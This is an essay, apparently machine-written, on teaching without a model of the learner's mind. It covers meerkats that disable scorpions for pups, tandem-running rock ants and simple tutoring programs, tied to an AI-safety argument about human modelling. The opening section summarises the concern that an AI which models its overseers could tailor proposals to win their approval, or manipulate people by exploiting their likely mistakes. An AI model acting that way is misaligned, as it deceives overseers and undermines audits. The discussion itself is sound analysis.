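# Teaching without a model of the learner's mind, in animals and in simple tutoring programs

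## What counts as teaching, and what the examples are meant to test

An adult meerkat that catches a scorpion while young pups are about will often remove the sting before giving the live animal to a pup. According to *Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008), the adult decides how far to disable the prey from the sound of the pups' begging calls, which change with age, and does not directly assess how well a pup can hunt. Many biologists call this teaching. Rock ants that lead nestmates to food and computer programs that move a pupil on after a set number of correct answers also help a learner without any known model of what the learner thinks. These cases interest students of animal behaviour and education, and they also bear on a claim from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm.

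The "inseparability claim", as it is called here, is that a system able to teach people well can therefore manipulate them, because both abilities draw on the same human model. A human model is an AI system's representation of human preferences, beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is influence that serves the influencer by exploiting the target's responses or bypassing the target's judgement.

Its nearest source is a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space here means the possible ways to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and two designs are close if a small mistake could turn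 one into the other. Engineers trying to build a system that models people accurately might, because of a bug, build one that uses its model to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant give two main reasons for caution about human models. One is that such models can make audits less informative. Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design a city's transit network and test its proposals on invented city data. If the system has no model of people, a proposal that looks good to the engineers probably is good, because the system had no information about what would please them. If it does model people, it may have fitted the proposal to what the engineers would approve, so their approval is weaker evidence that the proposal is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies old tests instead of the material, whose mark increasingly reflects skill at passing tests rather than knowledge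 of the subject.

The other reason is that a bug can make a system misuse detailed information about human preferences. For example, if a programmer gets the sign of an objective wrong, the system pursues the opposite of what people want. A system with a good psychological model of people could also manipulate them, because it can infer which mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to what it does.

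Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive. They concede that a system without human models may be hard to put to good use, and that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who set it. They also write "very close", which is a weaker claim than saying that modelling people and manipulating them are the same capacity.

Their post is about human models in general, and teaching appears in it only through the analogy with tests. Applying it to teaching is an inference that needs an extra premise, that teaching people well takes an accurate model of people. If that premise holds, and a system with an accurate human model lies close to a manipulator, then a good artificial teacher also lies close to a manipulator. The meerkats, the ants and the simple programs test the extra premise. If a teacher can produce real learning with no model of the learner's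 mind, the premise fails as a general rule, though it may still hold for some kinds of teaching. The examples do not directly test whether having a human model brings a system close to manipulation.

### How much a teacher can know about a learner

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, ignorance and goals, to others. A teacher who has it can reason that a child writes "goed" because the child believes every past tense ends in "-ed". Much teaching happens without this ability. A learner model is any stored representation of a particular learner that the teacher updates and uses to choose what to do next, and an ordinary mark book can serve as one. Some teachers do not have a learner model either. Five levels of learner information cover the range from these teachers to those who use theory of mind.

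| Level | What the teacher's choice depends on | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the learner; everyone gets the same lesson | A teacher reads the same chapter aloud to every class, every year |
| 1 | A cue that merely goes with progress | A teacher gives harder books to the older year group |
| 2 | The learner's observed performance | A teacher moves a pupil on after three correct sums in a row |
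| 3 | A numerical estimate of what the learner knows | A teacher puts the chance that a pupil has learned to add fractions at 80% and revises the figure after each answer |
| 4 | Attributed beliefs and goals | A teacher realises that a pupil thinks a longer decimal is always a larger number, and picks an example to unsettle that belief |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 is easy to miss. A tally of correct answers is at level 2 because it records only the pupil's performance. A probability that the pupil has mastered the skill is at level 3 because it describes her knowledge, which the teacher has to infer from her performance. The two can differ, since a pupil can guess right or make a mistake on a sum she understands.

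A mind-blind policy is a rule for teaching that works at levels 0 to 2, without representing what the learner knows or believes. As the mark book shows, such a policy may still include a learner model if the model records only answers. A fixed policy is a rule that does not change during use, though its output may depend on cues or answers. A policy can be both, but neither property implies the other. A program that revises its estimate of a pupil's knowledge by the same formula after every answer follows a fixed policy at level 3, so it is not mind-blind. A teacher who shuffles the order of exercises each term and keeps whichever order raises marks has a changing policy, but it can still be mind-blind because the teacher may never consider what any pupil believes.

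Level 1 teaching works only to the extent that its cue tracks the pupil's progress. A teacher who assigns harder books to the older year group will usually be right, but will also give them to a pupil who missed a year through illness. This weakness is useful to researchers because a teacher that relies on a cue will make predictable mistakes when the cue doesn't match the pupil's ability.

### A definition with no reference to minds

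Early work on animal teaching took the schoolteacher as its standard case. Definitions stressed the teacher's intention to educate, and since researchers can rarely establish what an animal intends, those definitions in effect reserved teaching for humans. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, proposed a functional definition instead, one that looks at what the behaviour does and costs. It has three criteria:

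1. The teacher modifies its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer.
2. The modified behaviour costs the teacher something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
3. As a result, the observer acquires knowledge or a skill earlier, more rapidly or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would not have learned at all.

The full wording adds that the teacher's behaviour encourages or punishes the pupil, gives it experience or sets it an example. Of the three criteria, the first excludes animals that others happen to copy. The second is meant to exclude behaviour that benefits the performer directly, with any learning as a by-product. The third excludes behaviour from which no one learns, however well-meant or elaborate.

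Caro and Hauser knowingly left out two conditions earlier writers had assumed: that the teacher responds to the pupil's changing skills or knowledge, and that it can attribute mental states. They argued that natural selection acts on the effects of behaviour. Suppose a parent has an inherited tendency to bring weaker prey to smaller young. If those young learn to hunt sooner and more of them survive, the tendency can spread, whether or not any parent understands that its offspring are ignorant. Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, similarly argues that representing an intention to teach has no adaptive value by itself, and that only the teaching behaviour does. So even a teacher at level 0 on the scale above can qualify.

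The pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa, is an example of a case that meets the criteria for teaching. Adults give a "purr" call when they bring food to nestlings. Hoppitt and colleagues found strong evidence in the literature that calling uses energy, and that nestlings learned the right response earlier when experimenters exposed them to extra pairings of call and food. Adults later use the same call to lead young birds to food patches and away from danger. An adult could do all of this without representing what a nestling knows, although Hoppitt and colleagues leave open whether the call has some other function at the nest.

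Some behaviour meets all three criteria but doesn't look like teaching. Parents feed their young only when the young are present, feeding takes time and energy, and the young may pick up a taste for what they are fed. But feeding probably evolved because it keeps offspring alive, and the acquired taste is incidental. Hoppitt and colleagues therefore separate what teaching is from how an observer detects it. They define teaching as behaviour adapted for passing on knowledge or skills, and treat the three criteria as a test for detecting it. The test may wrongly include parental feeding, and it may miss behaviour that benefits the performer directly but that selection has further shaped because others learn from it. If a behaviour would benefit the tutor even when no one learns from it, they ask for additional evidence that selection has modified it to promote learning. One such piece of evidence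 would be that the tutor responds to feedback from its pupil.

A songbird that sings through the season whether or not young birds listen is not teaching, even though the young may learn a great deal from it. Taylor, in *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird* (2021), notes that birds raised without any song to copy often develop abnormal song, so the pupil gains a lot and the third criterion is easily met. The singer fails the first criterion because it behaves the same way with or without novices present. If it sings to attract a mate, it also has an immediate interest of its own. Taylor describes this as one school of thought about song learning generally, in which the tutor simply goes about its daily business near a bird that knows less.

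Laboratory practice makes the point more sharply. Chaffinches and white-crowned sparrows will learn good copies of a song from a loudspeaker. No one would credit the loudspeaker with teaching, so a learner's success, even when it depends wholly on a model, does not show that a teacher was at work. (Other species are fussier. Sedge wrens need a live tutor to develop normal song.)

Singing may count as teaching if the singer alters its song for the young. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms of speech and vocal learning* reports that Chen and colleagues found that tutors did this, and that social influences on the young birds' attention to song improved learning. The article compares the change to the way people alter their speech for infants. Such singing could meet the first and third criteria, but its cost to the singer would still need to be measured.

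Taylor proposes her own candidate, the Australian pied butcherbird. An adult sang to a young bird in a style that matched neither the species' formal song, which butcherbirds deliver at night in spring, nor subsong, which is soft, rambling practice. The adult sang by day, outside spring, at full strength and with pauses between phrases. It also appeared to punish the young bird with threatening beak claps and possibly a peck, and to encourage it with a morsel of food from its store. These observations are suggestive, but they come from a single field site. Songbirds also commonly memorise a song months before they try singing it, so it is hard to show that this episode taught the young bird anything. Whether a songbird teaches has to be judged by species and occasion, so there is no general answer for songbirds. The answer also depends on whether someone has compared the singer's behaviour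 with and without a pupil present.

### Definitions that begin with the teacher's mind

Psychologists have often preferred a mentalistic definition of teaching, which requires the teacher to intend to change what the pupil knows or to recognise the pupil's ignorance. Kline collects several versions. Pearson (1989) defines teaching as behaviour intended to facilitate learning in another. Ziv and Frye (2004) require both teacher and pupil to recognise intentions and differences in knowledge. Olson and Bruner (1996) give the most direct argument, that a would-be teacher without theory of mind cannot ascribe ignorance to anyone and so will not try to teach.

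The practical idea behind these definitions is that a teacher has to know when someone's knowledge is missing, incomplete or distorted, and also how people learn (Strauss et al., 2002). This idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the band of tasks just beyond what a child can already do. Teachers help most when they set tasks within that band, and on the mentalistic view they can find it only by using theory of mind. Studies of children give this view some support, since children who do better on tests of theory of mind also teach more or use more effective methods. This correlation suggests that some forms of teaching work better when the teacher has theory of mind, but it cannot establish that every form depends on it, because all the children belong to a species that has it.

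Supporters of this view accept the reports of what meerkats and ants do, but do not think the behavior should be called teaching. Csibra (2007), whom Kline quotes, thought the established animal cases were poor examples of what people ordinarily mean by teaching, and suggested "scaffolding" or "charitable information donation" as better names. Others reserve the word "teaching" for behavior that involves foresight and planning, or language.

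A mentalistic definition of teaching excludes animals before anyone has watched them. It is also hard to apply to people, because it is unclear how much of the help that adults give involves any theory about the learner's mind. Hoppitt and colleagues point to Iranian tribal communities, where novices learn to weave rug patterns in near silence, mostly from demonstrations that no one stages for them, with an occasional intervention. Much human learning happens this way. Some anthropologists restrict the word "teaching" further, to the explicit verbal instruction of Western-style schools. By their definition, a Warao canoe builder in South America who corrects the position of his son's hand is not teaching, although he clearly is by most mentalistic definitions.

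The animal behaviour researchers Byrne and Rapaport raised a different complaint in their 2011 commentary *What are we learning from teaching?*, questioning whether the functional perspective helps to explain human teaching. Thornton and McAuliffe (2012), in *Teaching can teach us a lot*, summarise the commentary as three objections: Caro and Hauser's definition is too restrictive, it misses teaching that corrects the failings of individual slow learners, and it holds back research on the cognition that underlies human teaching. The objection about slow learners has some force. If a mother helps only when one of her young falls behind, her help may bring it level with its siblings but no further. A comparison of taught with untaught young would then find no advantage, and a researcher would judge the third criterion unmet.

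According to Taylor, Byrne and Rapaport's remedy is to provisionally treat observations of "most likely teaching" as teaching. Thornton and McAuliffe defend the definition, answering that researchers can apply it to individuals as well as to populations. In the imagined case, that would mean comparing the laggard with how it would have fared without its mother's help. They welcome research on cognition but see no reason to give up rigour for it, and they recommend asking first whether teaching occurs and then, if it does, how the animal achieves it. Rapaport and Byrne (2012) continued the argument that September in *Reply to Thornton & McAuliffe (2012)*.

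Thornton and McAuliffe have the stronger argument on method. A researcher who counts probable teaching as teaching loses the evidence that pupils learn, which is what makes the meerkat and ant cases interesting. But Byrne and Rapaport were right about where to look for more demanding cognition. A teacher that corrects one pupil's particular failing needs at least level 2. It cannot work at level 0, and it cannot rely on a cue such as age, because the slow learner and its siblings are the same age.

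### Teaching sorted by the problem it solves

Kline thinks much of this disagreement arises because researchers in different disciplines study different things but call them all teaching. Her framework keeps a functional definition, behaviour that evolved to facilitate learning in others, and divides teaching according to what prevents the pupil from learning. The pupil may not be attending to the relevant information, may not have access to it, or both.

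Kline's examples come from fieldwork in Fiji. Children may be eager to learn a task that they can only pick up by watching closely. Women who are cooking let them put their hands in the bowls and grab the mixing tools, which Kline calls teaching by social tolerance. Other tasks may be too difficult or dangerous for a child to attempt alone. One four-year-old seemed to know how to fetch water from a well with a bucket and rope but lacked the strength, so his uncle helped him, slowly and with a lot of spilling. Kline calls this opportunity provisioning. When a learner fails to notice something within reach, an adult can point to it, which is stimulus or local enhancement. Learners may also fail to notice consequences. Small children in Fiji do not know that touching another person's head is taboo, and they learn this when people scold them, which is evaluative feedback. Finally, a learner may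 lack both attention and access, as when a father explains to his eight-year-old daughter, with words and gestures, how to extract a turtle's intestine, which Kline calls direct active teaching.

Animal and human teaching overlap a good deal when sorted this way. Kline finds candidate animal cases of the first four types, including meerkats for opportunity provisioning and tandem-running ants for local enhancement. For direct active teaching, she finds only Boesch's (1991) anecdotal account of two occasions when chimpanzee mothers may have demonstrated how to crack nuts.

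We can also use the framework to ask when each type of teaching, and each task, requires theory of mind. Every teacher must supply information that is new to the pupil and that the pupil can use. Theory of mind solves this problem of relevance. When a pupil's needs follow reliably from its age or maturity, a cue to that stage also solves it, because the teacher can offer whatever usually helps then. Kline suggests that some human behaviour may work this way. Adults may use baby talk because infants delight them or because they like to see babies react, without trying to build the babies' vocabulary.

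She takes a third solution from Csibra and Gergely. A teacher can explicitly represent what it knows about a task, compare the pupil's performance with that knowledge, and correct any differences. Such a teacher needs to think about its own knowledge but does not distinguish what the pupil knows from what the pupil does. A music teacher who stops a student at each wrong note could be teaching this way. This is level 2 on the five-level scale, and it shows that a mind-blind policy can require considerable intelligence.

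Kline thinks theory of mind may be necessary when the teacher aims at conceptual change, which means reshaping the pupil's understanding until it matches a concept the teacher already has. It may also be necessary when pupils differ widely in what they know and no reliable cue reveals the differences. Both conditions apply to a class of adults with different misconceptions about inflation, but they barely apply to a litter of meerkat pups of the same age.

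Kline's types of teaching also differ in how open they are to manipulation. A pupil has to be somewhat credulous to benefit from a teacher, and a cheating teacher can exploit that. She judges social tolerance, enhancement and opportunity provisioning to be generally the least open to such abuse. In these types the pupil learns mostly by exploring, and the teacher has little influence over what the pupil concludes. A meerkat that gives a pup a maimed scorpion cannot easily make the pup believe something false about scorpions. If she is right, the best-known animal examples come from the kinds of teaching in which a dishonest teacher has least to gain. That limits how far they apply to a teacher that explains things in words.

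Commentators on Kline's article disagreed about how much the framework unifies. In *The benefits of an evolutionary framework for the investigation of teaching*, Ridley and Ashton (2015) objected that the framework still overlooks animal cases because it includes mentalistic and culture-based approaches, and they preferred a purely functional comparison across species. Caro (2015) likewise held that functional approaches can serve the study of human societies as well as of other animals. *Taxonomies for teaching and learning* (2014), a reply from psychology, argued that any classification should be based on the inferences a situation allows the learner to make, and not just on the circumstances of teaching, because those inferences govern how knowledge spreads through a group over time.

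### What a definition cannot settle

Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching does not mention the teacher's mental states, so no discovery about those states could disqualify a case. The definition therefore allows teaching without theory of mind by stipulation, just as a mentalistic definition rules it out by stipulation. If a critic of the inseparability claim cites the ants and the functional definition, and a defender replies that ants do not really teach, both have so far made a point only about how the word "teaching" is used.

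People who disagree about what counts as teaching can still agree on the empirical question of what learners gain and what the teacher must represent to produce that gain.

The first half of that question needs a baseline, because a pupil might have learned the same thing alone or by watching others, and only the difference counts as the teacher's contribution. The kind of gain matters too, as the argument about learners' inferences suggests. A pupil benefits from learning a skill that every member of its species needs a few weeks earlier than it otherwise would, and also from giving up a mistaken idea about fractions. If mind-blind policies can produce only the first kind of gain, the premise that good teaching requires a human model of the learner's mind could still hold for a large part of what people mean by education.

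The second half requires identifying the lowest level of learner information that suffices. For a simple tutoring program, anyone with the code can see what the program stores, though its author may have built a good deal of knowledge about pupils into the rule. Animals have no code to inspect, and ordinary observation seldom helps because age, skill and knowledge tend to rise together. An adult that gives harder tasks to more advanced young might be following any of levels 1 to 4. An experimenter has to distinguish these levels, for instance by pairing the cue of an experienced pupil with the abilities of a beginner and seeing which the adult's teaching follows.

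## How meerkats teach pups to handle dangerous prey

A young meerkat has to learn to eat animals that can injure it. Meerkats live in groups of 3 to 40 in the dry parts of southern Africa, and their prey includes lizards, spiders and scorpions. A scorpion's sting can kill a meerkat that does not process the scorpion properly, according to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*. Adults have some immunity to the venom, but Live Science's *Hunting 101* notes that the large pincers can still do them a lot of damage.

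Pups younger than about 90 days cannot subdue dangerous prey and very rarely find any. They live on what older group members, including their parents, bring them when they beg. This report calls these older animals helpers. Yet Hoppitt and colleagues report that by three months of age the young can feed themselves and handle a variety of difficult prey. In those few weeks, a pup needs practice with animals that it rarely finds and that might hurt it.

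### What helpers do with the prey

The main evidence on how pups get this practice comes from Thornton and McAuliffe's *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (2006). They worked at the Kuruman River Reserve in South Africa, where the meerkats were so used to people that observers could stand among them. The Mail & Guardian reported that they watched 13 groups. They observed the meerkats for more than 2,000 hours over 22 months and, according to Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?*, saw thousands of feeding events.

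A meerkat normally eats its catch immediately. When the group has young pups, it often kills or disables the prey first and then carries it to a begging pup. It usually disables a scorpion by biting off the sting, but the scorpion can still move and still has its pincers. As the pups get older, the meerkats feeding them kill less of the prey and hand over more of it intact.

As meerkat pups age, the chance that a prey item arrives dead, disabled or intact seems to change gradually, although people often describe the teaching as three stages, with dead prey first, then disabled prey, then intact prey. Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats* reports that younger pups received 65% of their prey alive, and other press reports put the share for the oldest pups at almost 90%. A scorpion without its sting also counts as alive in these figures.

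Helpers are also more likely to kill a large item than a small one before giving it to a pup. Although *Parabuthus* scorpions are much more venomous than *Opistophthalmus* scorpions, helpers kill them less often and hand them over intact more often. This is probably because *Opistophthalmus* is more aggressive and often gives inexperienced meerkats a painful pinch. Helpers removed the sting about equally often from both.

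After giving a pup prey, the helper stays and watches. If the pup ignores the prey, the helper may nudge it towards the pup. If the prey escapes, the helper may retrieve it, sometimes disabling it further before giving it back. Science News Explores reports that helpers recaptured escaped prey about a quarter of the time.

Giving pups live prey leaves the helper slightly worse off, as Caro and Hauser's second criterion requires. The helper could kill the prey with a single bite in a fraction of a second, but instead it stands by while a pup fumbles with the prey and perhaps loses it altogether. Saving the effort of killing doesn't explain this behavior, because a helper that wanted to save effort would give live prey only to older pups that could finish the job, and helpers also give it to young pups that regularly lose it. One lost scorpion matters little to a meerkat that may eat hundreds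 of small items in a day, and researchers have found no effect of this work on helpers' weight.

### The playback experiment

Pups' begging calls change as their skill grows, so observers cannot tell from feeding alone whether helpers respond to the calls or to the skill. Helpers often catch prey out of sight of the pups and kill or disable it on the spot, before carrying it to a pup. They may well hear the pups at that point, which suggests that they respond to the calls.

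In an experiment, Thornton and McAuliffe played recordings of begging calls that did not match the age of the pups in the group. In groups with young pups, the calls of old pups led helpers to deliver live prey, which the young pups could not yet handle. When groups with old pups heard the calls of young pups, helpers delivered a larger share of the prey dead.

Playing recordings of both young and old pups let the researchers test whether extra begging simply hurries the helpers, so that they skip killing the prey. If it did, helpers should have brought more live prey in response to both sets of recordings, but they brought less when they heard young pups. The result also counts against the idea that helpers follow an internal clock. Caro and Hauser had suggested that a parent's behaviour might follow hormonal changes after a birth, which could match the lesson to the pupil in a stable environment.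 A helper following such a clock would not have changed its behaviour in response to recordings.

The playback result counts equally against the idea that helpers judge skill. The recordings did not change the pups' abilities, so a helper that chose prey by how well the pups in front of it could hunt should have gone on killing prey for the young ones. Live Science described helpers as moving to intact prey once pups had "mastered" the disabled kind. If that were right, the choice would depend on the pups' observed performance, which is level 2. The playback result points instead to level 1, where the choice depends on a cue that only correlates with progress.

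Both halves of the experiment can be explained if helpers simply respond to the sound of the calls when deciding how to treat prey. The experiment cannot rule out that a helper hears an old pup's voice and concludes that a capable pup is nearby. The recordings would have deceived such a helper too, just as a schoolteacher, who has a theory of mind, will set the wrong work if she receives the wrong pupil's file. The University of Cambridge's *wild meerkats school their young*, a press release about the study, describes helpers as recognising pups' age by their calls. Even this may assume too much, because a helper need not represent age if an older-sounding call makes it less likely to kill the prey.

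Later experiments show how strongly begging calls control feeding. Santema and Clutton-Brock (2012), in *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, tested whether a dominant female bullies helpers into working harder when pups beg more. They placed a loudspeaker about three metres from her and played four 20-minute recordings of begging. Adults repeatedly brought food to the loudspeaker, as they would to a pup. Each time, the experimenters paused the sound, and the adult then gave the food to the nearest pup (61% of cases) or ate it (39%).

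*Why do meerkat pups stop begging?* describes a similar test in groups where the pups had already stopped begging. Adults resumed feeding when they heard recorded calls, so they had not lost their response to begging as the pups grew up. In *Cortisol levels are positively associated with pup-feeding rates in male meerkats* (2005), recorded calls made male helpers feed pups more and raised their levels of the hormone cortisol, but not of prolactin or testosterone. These experiments concern whether and how much adults feed pups, and only Thornton and McAuliffe's playback bears directly on how adults prepare the prey. But by showing that recorded calls can prompt adults to bring food, the other experiments make it more plausible that calls also affect whether adults deliver a scorpion alive.

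The same work on why pups stop begging also bears on what helpers can learn from a pup's calls. The researchers gave some pups food in a way that imitated being fed, and others in a way that imitated finding it themselves. The two treatments made no difference to how the pups' begging and foraging then changed. If success at finding food doesn't change the sound of the calls either, helpers can't tell from the calls that a pup has become good at it, and can learn little beyond the pup's age.

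### The training experiment

The playback shows what helpers respond to, but not whether pups learn from live prey. Pups also get better at hunting as they grow, whatever helpers feed them, so improvement alone doesn't show that they learned from the live prey.

Thornton and McAuliffe took over the feeding for three days to separate the effects of practice from those of growth. They gave some pups four live scorpions a day, with the stings removed, and gave their siblings either dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg, so only the first group could practise on moving prey. The egg controlled for the extra food, since a well-fed pup might be stronger. The dead scorpions controlled for familiarity with the taste, smell and shape of a scorpion.

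These pups later handled live scorpions faster and more skillfully than their siblings in either of the other groups. According to Science News Explores, all of them subdued a live scorpion, compared with about a third of the pups that had eaten egg. Using siblings strengthens the comparison because the pups had the same parents and helpers and lived in the same part of the desert.

The trial was small, and the strength of its evidence depends on how many pups were in each of these two groups. With three pups per group, for example, all three scorpion-fed pups and one egg-fed pup would have succeeded. If training made no difference and those four successes fell at random among the six pups, all three scorpion-fed pups would succeed one time in five. With six pups per group, six successes against two would occur by chance one time in 33, and with nine per group, nine against three would occur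 one time in 221. The gap is therefore large enough to be persuasive with a modest number of pups, but a trial of this kind cannot show precisely how much the training helps.

The pups had their practice in addition to their usual diet, so the experiment measured the effect of extra lessons, not of having any lessons. It did not compare the usual progression from dead to intact prey with another order, or test whether nudging helps. It also did not show a lasting advantage. Hoppitt and colleagues summarise the benefit as learning to handle scorpions at an earlier age, and pups without the extra practice presumably catch up.

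The experimenters' teaching also used less information than a helper's. They gave every pup in the live-scorpion group four stingless scorpions a day, regardless of how its calls sounded or how well it was doing. This level 0 lesson worked. The pups seem to have needed a supply of live prey that could not sting them. The helper's attention to begging calls may matter mainly because it spares very young pups from prey they cannot manage and keeps helpers from losing too much food.

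### The rule, line by line

The observations and the playback together suggest a rule that fits in a few lines. This version is a reconstruction in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

```
when a helper catches prey:
    if no pup is begging:
        eat the prey
    otherwise:
        make killing more likely if the prey is large or aggressive
        make killing less likely the older the begging calls sound
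        kill the prey, disable it or leave it intact, by those odds
        carry it to a begging pup

while the pup has the prey:
    if the pup ignores it:         nudge it towards the pup
    if the prey escapes:           sometimes fetch it back
    if the pup struggles with it:  disable it further
```

| Part of the rule | What the helper responds to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Feed a pup or eat the prey | Whether any pup is begging | 0 |
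| Adjust for the kind of prey | The size and aggression of the prey | 0 |
| Adjust for the sound of the calls | A cue that changes with the pup's age | 1 |
| Nudge ignored prey | What the pup is doing with the prey | 2 |
| Fetch back escaped prey | The pup's failure to hold the prey, or just the prey running away | 2 at most |
| Disable the prey further | The pup's difficulty in handling it | 2 |

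The begging in the first entry signals only that a pup wants food. It starts the lesson but doesn't affect how hard the lesson will be. The entry could still be disputed, since begging is something the learner does.

Nudging most invites a richer interpretation. A helper would be at level 4 if it nudged a scorpion because it thought the pup had not noticed it or was too timid to take it. But the helper might nudge simply because it sees an untouched scorpion beside a pup, without considering why the pup has left it alone. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need pups that ignore prey for different reasons. A helper following the simpler rule would nudge the prey for both a full pup and a frightened one. A helper that understood the difference might leave the full pup alone and disable the prey for the frightened one. Hoppitt and colleagues credit helpers with some sensitivity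 to the pups' performance, and level 2 is enough to account for everything they describe.

Fetching prey back may require even less understanding of the pup's mind, because a meerkat has its own reasons to chase a fleeing scorpion. It looks like teaching because the helper then returns the scorpion to the pup. Disabling the prey further is harder to explain as anything other than teaching, because the helper makes the task easier when the pup struggles, as a human tutor does when she swaps a hard sum for an easier one.

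Even so, this adjustment concerns the item that the pup already has. Hoppitt and colleagues do not describe helpers that remember a pup's clumsy attempt and bring it something easier next time. If helpers relied on a record of past attempts, the recorded calls of old pups should have had less effect on them, because the young pups in the group would have had a record of failure. So we need not suppose that helpers have a learner model, even one as simple as a record of each pup's successes and failures. The begging calls set the difficulty of the next item, and the pup's performance affects what the helper does with that item after delivering it.

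This division of labour partly makes up for the weakness of a level 1 cue. A pup that is slow for its age will sound like its siblings, so it will receive the same intact scorpions. But a helper that sees the pup struggling can make the prey safer. This may be an example of the help for slow learners that Byrne and Rapaport say the functional definition misses, though it doesn't require the helper to know which pup is slow.

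Every part of the rule works at level 2 or below, so the policy is mind-blind. Together with the training experiment, this counts against the extra premise behind the inseparability claim, that teaching well requires a model of the learner's mind. But this evidence is limited to one kind of lesson, in which every pup needs the same skill at about the same age and the scorpion supplies most of the feedback.

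### Which helpers teach more

In *Variation in contributions to teaching by meerkats*, Thornton (2008) found that helpers' earlier experience with pups made no significant difference to how much they contributed. If teaching depended on understanding pups, one might expect experienced helpers to teach better, or at least more. Younger helpers, which were still growing, did however contribute less than older ones. They were less likely to give away live prey when they fed a pup, and they tended to spend less time watching the pup handle it.

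Thornton explains this by pointing out that young helpers need time and food for their own growth, and they give up both when they hand over a live scorpion and stand guard over it. They rely more on a less demanding method, letting a pup take food directly from their mouths. An earlier observer had suggested that this direct feeding also taught pups about new foods. But there is no clear evidence that helpers use it mainly for unfamiliar prey, and the young helpers that use it most are the least able to spare the time and food for teaching.

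How much helpers taught also varied with the pups, the group and ecological conditions. For example, helpers spent longer watching pups from small litters, where each pup has fewer rivals for a helper's time. Unlike other forms of helping in meerkats, teaching did not detectably depend on how well nourished the helper was. Thornton takes this as a sign that teaching demands fairly little of helpers, and suggests that sharing this small burden among many of them may have made it easier for teaching to evolve.

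The finding about experience fits a fixed policy that a meerkat does not revise as it raises more pups. The support is weak, because the study may have missed a real effect, and a measure of how much helpers contribute may not capture improvements in how well they do it. Another experiment better shows how narrow the rule is. Researchers trained adult meerkats to get food from an apparatus and then let other group members approach. The trained adults were more likely to block young onlookers than old ones, even though the young had the most to learn.

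## How ants lead nestmates along a route

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* is two to three millimetres long and lives on the south coast of England. Meerkat pups all have to learn much the same thing about scorpions, but rock ants need to learn new routes because food turns up in new places and the colony sometimes has to move to a new nest. Ant species with large colonies often lay scent trails that many workers can follow at once. Rock ant colonies are small, and a worker that has found something useful leads her nestmates there one at a time. This is called a tandem run, and the follower keeps contact with the leader by touch.

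In *Teaching in tandem-running ants*, Franks and Richardson (2006) argued that tandem running is teaching. As far as they knew, it was the first case of teaching in a non-human animal where information passes both ways between teacher and pupil.

### The steps of a run

A run repeats a short cycle:

1. An ant that has found food or a possible nest site gives off a short-range scent, which attracts one nestmate.
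2. The leader walks towards the goal. The follower stays close behind and taps the leader's hind legs and abdomen with its antennae.
3. After a few centimetres the follower breaks away and walks in a loop, probably to learn landmarks.
4. The leader, no longer feeling any taps, stands still.
5. The follower comes back and taps the leader, which walks on.

The two ants also adjust their speeds to the gap between them. According to the University of Bristol's press release about the study, *Nature paper* (2006), the leader slows down and the follower speeds up when the gap grows too large, and they do the opposite when it gets too small.

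Followers do not seem to rely on seeing the leader. In *Blinkered teaching*, Franklin, Richardson and colleagues painted over the eyes of leaders, followers or both, and the ants could still form pairs and travel together. Touch matters more, although ants can manage with less of it. *Restricted antennal movement impacts the tandem running dynamics in a ponerine ant* (2024) describes an experiment on an ant from a different subfamily, in which researchers impaired the antennae of some ants during nest moves. The moves took longer, but pairs needed about six to nine seconds on average to start a run, whether or not one of the ants had impaired antennae.

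Richardson told the University of Bristol that if an experimenter removes the follower and taps the leader with a hair at least twice a second, the leader carries on. These taps don't show whether a follower has learned anything about the route, so the leader cannot be checking for this before it moves on.

This matters because Franks described the taps as the pupil's signal that it has taken in part of the lesson. A follower usually taps after it has looked around, so the taps may well correlate with learning, but an ant that walked in a loop and remembered nothing could tap in the same way. The leader's policy is mind-blind whether we treat a tap as a sign of how well the follower is keeping up or of how well it knows the route. On the five-level scale, the tap is observed performance (level 2) in the first case and only a cue correlated with progress (level 1) in the second.

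### What the leader gives up

In the 2006 experiments, the food was sugar about 15 centimetres from the nest, according to Milius's *Little Professor*. Live Science's *Ant School* reports that ants with a leader found the food in 201 seconds on average, while ants without one took 310. The leader could have made the journey nearly four times as fast alone. These results fit Caro and Hauser's criteria for teaching, because the leader changes its behaviour for the follower and loses time by doing so, and the follower learns sooner where the food is.

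On a single trip, the leader seems to lose more time than the follower saves. If a run takes about 201 seconds, a leader travelling alone would need about 50, so it loses roughly 150 seconds to save its nestmate 109. The colony can still benefit overall if the follower uses the route again or shows it to others, and followers often become leaders. Franks told Live Science that the ants are close relatives and that their society as a whole benefits.

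Rock ants can also carry a nestmate, which is quicker than leading it. When a colony changes nests, ants lead the first nestmates to the new site by tandem running, then carry the rest once enough have gathered there. A carried ant travels upside down and backwards, as Milius notes, and does not learn the way. If leaders only had to get a nestmate to the right place, they could carry it from the start. Their use of the slower method suggests that natural selection has shaped tandem runs for learning. Hoppitt and colleagues ask for this kind of additional evidence when a behaviour might have some other purpose.

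### Whether the leader judges its follower

Some researchers think that a true teacher has to evaluate its pupil. In *Teaching with evaluation in ants* (2007), Thomas Richardson, Alasdair Houston, Nigel Franks and colleagues tested whether ant leaders do this. They removed the follower partway through a run and timed how long the leader waited before giving up. Leaders waited longer if the run had gone further, and gave up sooner if it had been slow. The waiting time also depended on the value of the goal.

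The value of the goal, such as a good nest site, does not depend on which ant is following. The effect of distance is harder to interpret. Waiting could be worthwhile for a leader that has almost arrived because it has already spent a lot of time on the run, or because it has little left to do if the follower comes back. The follower has probably learned more of the route by then too, but the leader does not need to take that into account to behave as it does.

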